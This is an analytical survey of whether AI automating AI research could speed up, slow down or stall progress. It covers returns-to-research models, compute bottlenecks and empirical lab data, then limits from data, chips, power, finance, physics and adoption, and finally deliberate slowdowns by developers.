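A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, but models can predict results only partly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict the score. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of about 0.61 times the usual change between scores. Random variation alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21 on the same scale. The models' error is about halfway between these two figures.

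Completing a whole project is harder than completing its parts. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes tasks that take an agent from a research idea to working code and a written report. The best agent often got 60% to 70% of the steps right but finished only 3% of the tasks without a mistake. Errors adding up across steps could explain this. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete all ten in about 3% of attempts. Several stronger models have appeared since the spring, and a modest gain on each step can greatly increase the share of tasks completed. At 95% per step, an agent would complete all ten steps in about 60% of attempts.

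Research at a leading laboratory is also messier than most of these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their tasks need only one chip, usually take under ten minutes to score and involve no coordination with other agents. The tasks supply the problem, so they don't test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

For now, people choose most of the problems, build the tests and decide which results to believe. AI systems do a large and growing share of the rest of the work.

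## Does AI-driven improvement speed up, slow down or stop?

As AI systems do more of the research, more effort goes into building the next system. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each new one tends to take more effort than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which of these effects is stronger. Economists can compare them with a simple model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how ideas make economies grow. Most of the recent papers on AI that improves AI use some version of this model.

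### A simple model of research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let S be research effort. In the model,

growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

where k only sets the units. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but it is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the software is four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it only half as fast in percentage terms.

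Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so they can estimate it from past data. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

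Small differences in λ matter a lot. The table shows how many years each doubling takes if β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. The last column also caps efficiency at 1,000 times its starting level.

| Doubling | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) | λ = 0.6, with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4th | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| 7th | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.73 |
| 8th | 0.62 | 1.62 | 0.76 |
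| 9th | 0.57 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 0.54 | 1.87 | never |

With λ at 0.6 and no limit, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit within about 15 years of the start. Nothing real can do this, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it. Ord treats the date of the infinity as a point before which something outside the model must take over. The infinity also depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next. If each round takes at least a month, at most 180 rounds fit in 15 years, and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that growth could still be faster than exponential.

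If λ is 0.4, progress keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling. There would be about 30 doublings in the first century, a billionfold improvement, but the hundredth doubling alone would take more than 900 years.

Progress can be very fast at first even if it later slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in roughly a year. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, if AI matched top researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The leading companies now employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold as a result and only labour mattered,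 progress would become about 16 times as fast with λ at 0.4, and efficiency would have to improve a trillionfold before progress slowed to its original pace.

In the last column, the growth rate is multiplied by (1 − A/M), where M is the highest possible efficiency. This factor hardly matters at first, and the first seven doublings get faster and faster. The eighth takes slightly longer than the seventh, and the tenth never happens. Early acceleration therefore doesn't prove that there is no ceiling. Fixed hardware must have some limit, because it can run only a finite number of different programs, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability.

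Progress can also slow down long before any final limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end because AI is better at improving some parts of the software than others. The parts that AI can't improve come to use most of the compute, so further gains elsewhere hardly matter. Some parts also have low ceilings. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

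*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a similar model to several research groups and finds that sharing improvements can make progress self-sustaining across the field even when no group could sustain it alone. Suppose that each improvement at a laboratory leads to further improvements there that are 0.6 times as large. On its own, the laboratory's gains shrink with every round. If each improvement also leads to ones 0.3 times as large at each of two rivals, and the rivals' improvements spread in the same way, each round's total gains are 1.2 times the previous round's. This is a good theoretical reason to think that sharing can do more than help others catch up, although rising difficulty can still end the process.

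### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, presents the best-known evidence that they are. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. By the 2010s, doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

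This means β is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. Chip density doubled about 20 times in those four decades, while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was close to 5. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates of r for the price of computing power, about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips since 2006. They warn that these may be too high, because factories also became more efficient through practice and larger scale. So to rule out an explosion, sceptics have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows, not just that they get harder to find.

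For AI software, the estimates are closer to 1. Eth and Davidson collected several of them from Epoch AI's work on older types of program. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* examines newer AI methods, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the returns for running language models.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Plausible range | Source |
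|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Eth and Davidson; range from Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Logic problem solvers | 3.5 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |

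Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI software is about 1 to 4. They raised the estimates because most of them measure only how much compute developers need to train a model to a fixed standard. This leaves out gains from later training and scaffolds, and gains from new abilities. They suggest that each of these two omissions might up to double r. Raising the estimates seems reasonable, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement.

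Tadepalli's estimate is lower partly because it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which makes r only just above 1. But the efficiency figure is an average of estimates that vary widely. The falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test implies that models become 3.2 times as efficient each year, which would give an r of about 1.4. If we count only the algorithmic gains that Gundlach found to help equally at every scale, efficiency grows by about 9% a year and r is about 0.1.

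Tadepalli also argues that r alone doesn't determine whether AI-driven improvement speeds up, slows down or stops. If only total effort mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of a weak model may never solve a problem that needs a better one. Tadepalli's model therefore has a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up the rest of the work.

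To estimate how quickly this happens, Tadepalli used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli says the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This finding is more robust, and it suggests that AI may learn to do the tasks before it becomes efficient enough to do them in ever larger numbers.

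### Can thinking replace experiments?

A new training method usually needs testing, and tests need compute. If thinking can't replace those tests, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips. This compute-bottleneck objection is serious because researchers' supply of compute was also growing in the years the estimates of r cover, and nearly all of those estimates credit researchers with progress that may have come from the extra compute.

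The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for every car. If σ is 1 or more, labour alone can raise research output without limit. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour raises output, but only up to a maximum set by the amount of compute.

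A common formula for combining the two is

research output = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where E is compute for experiments and L is labour, each measured relative to today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. When L becomes enormous, L^ρ shrinks to almost nothing, and output levels off at about 32 times today's. With a σ of 0.5, it levels off at twice today's. Either way, the maximum applies to how much research gets done each year, not to how good AI can become. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a compute bottleneck would make progress slow down after the initial jump, but would not stop it.

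In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. These companies did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, so by this measure compute is not a bottleneck.

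Their second model, which counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, gave the opposite result. Although compute became cheaper, models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies did not respond by replacing experiments with staff, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more thinking adds nothing without more large experiments.

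The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute most of the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which is a big problem for the second model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but they are far apart.

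Papers from 2026 have not settled the matter. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, but takes it from a model of the whole economy. Here σ measures how easily AI and human work can replace each other across research tasks, and the paper leaves out experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

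Eth and Davidson argue that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If someone can train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a test starts, stop failing tests early and do work, such as building scaffolds, that needs no large training runs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

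The first of these replies works only if old, small experiments remain informative. If the largest models grow as fast as software improves, a useful test will need the same share of the chips as before. Whitfill and Wu add that learning from tests a thousandth of the full size is a one-off gain. It raises the number of useful experiments a thousandfold but doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating, unless researchers keep getting better at learning from small tests.

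There is now some evidence that better choices about what to test can replace some compute, since the leading models in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments have quickly become better at making those choices. But the tasks in those experiments fit on one chip, and Gundlach's work suggests that the most valuable ideas deliver their full benefit only at large scale. σ seems unlikely to be zero, but it could easily be below 1.

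Time could be a bottleneck too, even with plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and a bigger staff can't shorten it. A developer could instead keep improving the same model through later rounds of training, though nobody knows how much it would improve.

### Explosion or friction?

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that a software-driven explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. They do not predict this, and they acknowledge that compute, hard tasks and long training runs could each prevent it.

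Progress could also speed up well before AI does all the research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, described a gradual speed-up in which researchers give each generation of models more of their work, and the field moves faster each time. Tadepalli's model likewise allows an explosion without full automation, as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in 2025 that friction would slow AI-driven improvement. He was responding to *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI research could become up to 100 times as fast within a few years. Lambert called this very unlikely. He expected AI to be good at trial and error on narrow signals such as loss or a benchmark score. He thought this would make models a bit better, but would not produce the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3 or build o1. He also argued that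 progress depended heavily on growing compute and that each new gain cost more than the last.

In a comment on the essay, a reader who thought a software explosion was likely replied that the forecast already allowed for much of this. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman programmers would make research only about five times as fast, and the reader's own guess was three. The larger speed-ups would come from AI that was better than the best people at all of AI research, including its messy parts. Both sides therefore accept that automating programming is not enough for these larger speed-ups, but they disagree about how soon AI will learn the rest of AI research.

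Recent evidence weakens one of Lambert's arguments. He thought it unlikely that companies so short of compute would give AI agents doing research "free rein" over billions of dollars' worth of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell how large it has become, and people may still supervise most of that work. But AI agents are clearly using a growing part of the budget. The evidence fits Lambert's point about ideas better, since neither the models nor the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments invented a new component.

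In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. The two views are compatible because an economy has feedback loops that a research laboratory lacks. AI can raise output, and people can spend some of the extra output on chips and data, which removes some of the bottlenecks. This takes much longer than rewriting software because someone has to build the factories.

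Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI progress may speed up in some areas before others. A system could become very good at making training more efficient, where it can test ideas quickly, and still improve slowly at work where success is hard to measure. In that case, algorithms would improve faster and faster with little effect on most of the economy.

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth of effective compute (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. AI experts gave it a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. These predictions are about different events, and r might be below 1 even for a system like the one Clark described.

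### What have laboratories measured?

AI has quickly taken over a lot of the work at Anthropic. According to figures Chan and colleagues collected from the company, the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

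Measures of how much faster people work are less consistent. A METR study from early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. By 2026, technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 times. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024.

None of these figures measures how much AI progress itself has sped up. If writing code took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. If experiments limit progress, the gain would be even smaller. People also tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, and an increase in lines of code can come from writing longer code for the same task.

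Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how large the gains would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They used Epoch AI's capability index and made three estimates:

1. Software efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year, so r was about 1.
2. A 1% improvement in software efficiency raised capability by about 0.065 points on the index.
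3. Research productivity would therefore have to rise by at least 15% for each point gained.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave researchers little clear benefit. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, their productivity would have risen by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's survey range, would be about 4% per point.

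So the feedback probably wasn't strong enough over that period to keep progress accelerating by itself. But the result could easily change. The 9% is an average, and the latest models probably provide a larger gain than the first ones did. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough.

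Faster progress in results would be better evidence, but it is hard to trace to a cause. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, which could be due to AI-assisted research or to the company catching up after a long stall. The laboratories hold much of the missing information, and could publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how their research budgets divide between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute to find out how far labour can replace compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

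## Which limits outside the software would remain?

Even if sharing, memory and self-programming all work as well as their advocates hope, developers would still need chips, electricity, data and money. People would also still decide how fast to build new systems and where to use them. A shortage of one input can stop progress, or only make it slower and more expensive.

### A warning about compute from 2020

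Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, argued that deep learning would soon become unaffordable. They collected 1,058 papers in five areas: classifying images, finding objects in them, answering questions, picking out names in text, and translating. In each area they compared the error rates of published systems with the computing behind them. On logarithmic scales the results fell roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to

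computing needed ∝ (1/error)^α

For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, α was about 9 when they counted the operations in one pass through the network. It was about 14 when they estimated the total computing used in training from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. Halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing if α is 9, and about 16,000 times as much if α is 14. Their theoretical argument put the lowest possible α at about 4, or 16 times as much computing, so they thought methods could improve a lot.

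The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing, since (11.5/5)¹⁴ is roughly 116,000. The cost of training would rise from around $1 million to around $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or switch to another kind of machine learning.

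Object detection is a good check because the projection for it was even more pessimistic. The error in 2020 was 46.7%, and reaching 30% was projected to take a billion times as much computing. By 2023, Zong and colleagues had reached about 34% in *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training*. On the 2020 curve, that would have taken something like a million times as much computing and cost about a trillion dollars. Their network had only about 300 million parameters, and they spent far less than that.

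The best error rate on ImageNet had fallen only to about 9% by 2023, but the 5% target was a poor one. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels on ImageNet's test pictures were wrong. If so, a model that identified every picture correctly would still miss the target.

Thompson and colleagues were right that the methods of 2020 could not go much further at a reasonable price, but they were wrong to expect the price to become a barrier soon. Researchers found better methods, and companies were willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a single system. Thompson and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of ten every three years. At that rate, algorithms alone would take 15 years to cut it by a factor of 100,000.

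### Is there enough data?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of human text useful for training, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and accounts for training a model on the same text several times. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, roughly an eighth of the estimated total.

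At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, at least 270 times the compute that McCandlish gave for most Claude models of 2026. However, developers often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same text would support only a tenth as many operations.

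Running out of new text would add little to average loss. In Hoffmann's formula with the 2022 constants, the loss from limited text was 0.163 for Chinchilla and would be 0.036 with 300 trillion tokens, regardless of model size. That remaining loss could still reflect a lot of valuable knowledge the model lacks, since a rare fact hardly affects the average.

Developers can also make more data. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, largely on text generated by other models. It outscored GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. As with distillation, a student model can outperform its teacher if someone selects and checks the examples. Reinforcement learning also produces its own training material, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

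Training repeatedly on unchecked model output is dangerous, though. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

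When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and each generation learns from 1,000 documents that the previous one wrote. The chance that none of the first 1,000 mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, no later model can learn the fact, because it is no longer in the training data. By the tenth generation, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

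Keeping the old data largely prevents model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing the data each round with adding new output to everything collected so far. In a simple linear model, the error after ten rounds of replacement is ten times the error after one round. If the data accumulate, it is 1.55 times after ten rounds and levels off at about 1.64 times. Developers keep their old data, so Shumailov's experiment is more a warning about careless practice than a forecast. Synthetic data still works best where it can be checked, so a shortage of human text will matter most in subjects that have no reliable way to check it.

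People show that a learner can manage with far less text. A child encounters perhaps 100 million words by about age 13, while 36 trillion tokens correspond to roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many. This comparison makes the child look more efficient than it is, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and asking questions, and doesn't learn dozens of languages or most of organic chemistry. But no one has shown that these differences account for the whole gap.

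Thompson and colleagues demonstrated one possible cause with a simulation in which several methods learned to predict an outcome determined by ten factors out of 1,000. A method given the ten relevant factors in advance needed 15 observations. One that used all 1,000 needed 1,500 to do as well, and a version of it that favoured simple explanations needed 175. Deep learning resembles the last of these. Evolution may have given children something closer to the first, by predisposing them to pay attention to what matters. If so, better built-in assumptions could reduce the need for data, although assumptions that leave out something important will limit a model's performance once it has plenty of examples.

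### Chips and electricity

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. They considered four constraints separately.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
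| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

These are middle estimates with wide ranges. Electricity runs short first, at about 10,000 times the compute that went into GPT-4.

An H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and draws around 1,400 watts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. To finish 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 58 million of these chips and 81 gigawatts, more than twice Britain's average electricity use. Sevilla and colleagues therefore assumed more efficient chips and much longer runs.

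Memory chips could also run short. A processor can only multiply numbers that its memory delivers, so each AI chip needs a lot of very fast memory. In a shortage, AI companies can try to outbid phone and computer makers, which would raise the AI companies' costs. The shortage would hold back the largest training runs only if memory makers couldn't supply enough at any price. It could last a few years, because new factories take that long to build.

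Training compute can't keep growing at its present rate far beyond 2030. The compute used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year for most of the deep learning era, while the amount of computation AI chips do per unit of energy grows about 1.4-fold a year. If both rates continued and training runs stayed the same length, the power needed for a run would grow nearly threefold a year. Starting from 5 gigawatts in 2030, it would pass 900 gigawatts in 2035, about twice the average electricity use of the United States.

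Slower growth in compute would delay progress but not stop it. Suppose compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips become more efficient, while better algorithms still made each operation 2.8 times as valuable every year. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would take 3.4 years instead of 1.9. It would take longer if a shortage of compute for experiments also slowed the search for better algorithms.

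### Who pays?

Money could run out before electricity does. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies may spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If that sum doubled every year, it would reach about $26 trillion in 2031, roughly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. Spending will have to grow much more slowly well before 2031.

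Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to Bloomberg figures that Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which will run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total overstates the money going to AI because it includes unrelated items such as content deals. But Alphabet's share alone is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier.

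The spending has pushed even Alphabet and Meta, which are among the most profitable companies in history, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on operations and investment than their businesses bring in. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, but they then depend more on what investors believe about AI.

The Bank of England warned about this dependence in November 2026. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular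 and opaque" and puts these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales rise, which attracts more investors. If the AI company then fails to earn enough, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

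A financial crisis could halt the growth of training budgets within months, much faster than a shortage of text or power would. But the chips and data centres would still exist, and new owners could buy them cheaply. Researchers would still have the published methods and could keep improving the software. Progress would stop only if investors also stayed unwilling to fund research for a long time.

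### The limits of physics

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy and matter within reach are finite, so a computer that erases information can do only a finite amount of calculation. A computer could in principle avoid releasing this heat by undoing its intermediate steps instead of erasing them. But a finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so even this computer could produce only a finite number of different results. Progress is therefore not literally unlimited, however much the software improves.

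Landauer's limit is too far away to help us predict much about the coming decades. For each operation, an H100 uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if an operation has to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become 240,000 times as efficient before they reached the limit, which would take about 37 years if efficiency grew 1.4-fold a year. Chips made of today's kind of transistor will probably run into other obstacles sooner. A limit on operations also doesn't determine how capable a program can be, because a better program can do more with the same number of operations. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so human ability is clearly physically possible on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power.

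### Limits on effects

AI could also keep getting more capable without changing the world much faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect abilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI a transformative technology. But they argue that it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change.

In medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but the drugs would still need clinical trials, which take years, because regulators require them and untested drugs can be dangerous. Suppose it takes three years to find a drug and eight to test and approve it. An AI system that found the drug in an afternoon would shorten the whole process from eleven years to about eight. Finding a hundred candidates in an afternoon would not shorten the trials either, although some might be better drugs.

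*AI as Normal Technology*, which two of the three writers published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had made the more general case that adoption can lag behind invention by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Earlier technologies support this. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

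Many AI company leaders think that superintelligent systems would remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues object that this view treats organisations and regulation as if they didn't matter. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, without considering how to ease it. They ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. So they think that reforming institutions could change the limits on AI's effects too.

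These limits are not evidence of a ceiling on deep learning. If a model designs a cure that then spends eight years in trials, the trials cause the delay, and the model was already good enough when they began. The limits also slow AI research least, because a laboratory can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as training ends, without waiting for a regulator's approval or reorganising a factory. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that AI will soon take over this research, because they find it weak at open-ended work without a clear test.

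Slow adoption could still indirectly limit how capable AI becomes. The companies borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars expect customers to pay for AI within a few years. If hospitals, courts and factories take twenty years to adopt it, the revenue may arrive too late to pay for the next generation of data centres, even if the models are excellent.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also hold back even when they have the chips, power and money to continue. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI's abilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026).

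On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

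The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay presumably because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run starts later but uses better methods.

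A delay has more effect if it comes after a model is finished but before the model is used to speed up research. Anthropic is also trying this by waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Lifland gives the likely effects of maintaining such a wait for as long as AI is accelerating its own development, and of the longer wait that Amodei suggests for legislation.

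| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians from a very uncertain model, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The exact figures are less useful than the comparison between measures, in which a two-week wait for every new model matters more than a six-week delay to one training run.

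Amodei and Lifland both want slower development, but they disagree about how much slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

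Competition from China makes it hard for American companies to slow down for long on their own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they paused for longer than that while Chinese developers carried on, they would lose their lead and Chinese developers would begin to advance the frontier. Lifland therefore concludes that a slowdown long enough to make the risks very small would probably need an agreement with China.
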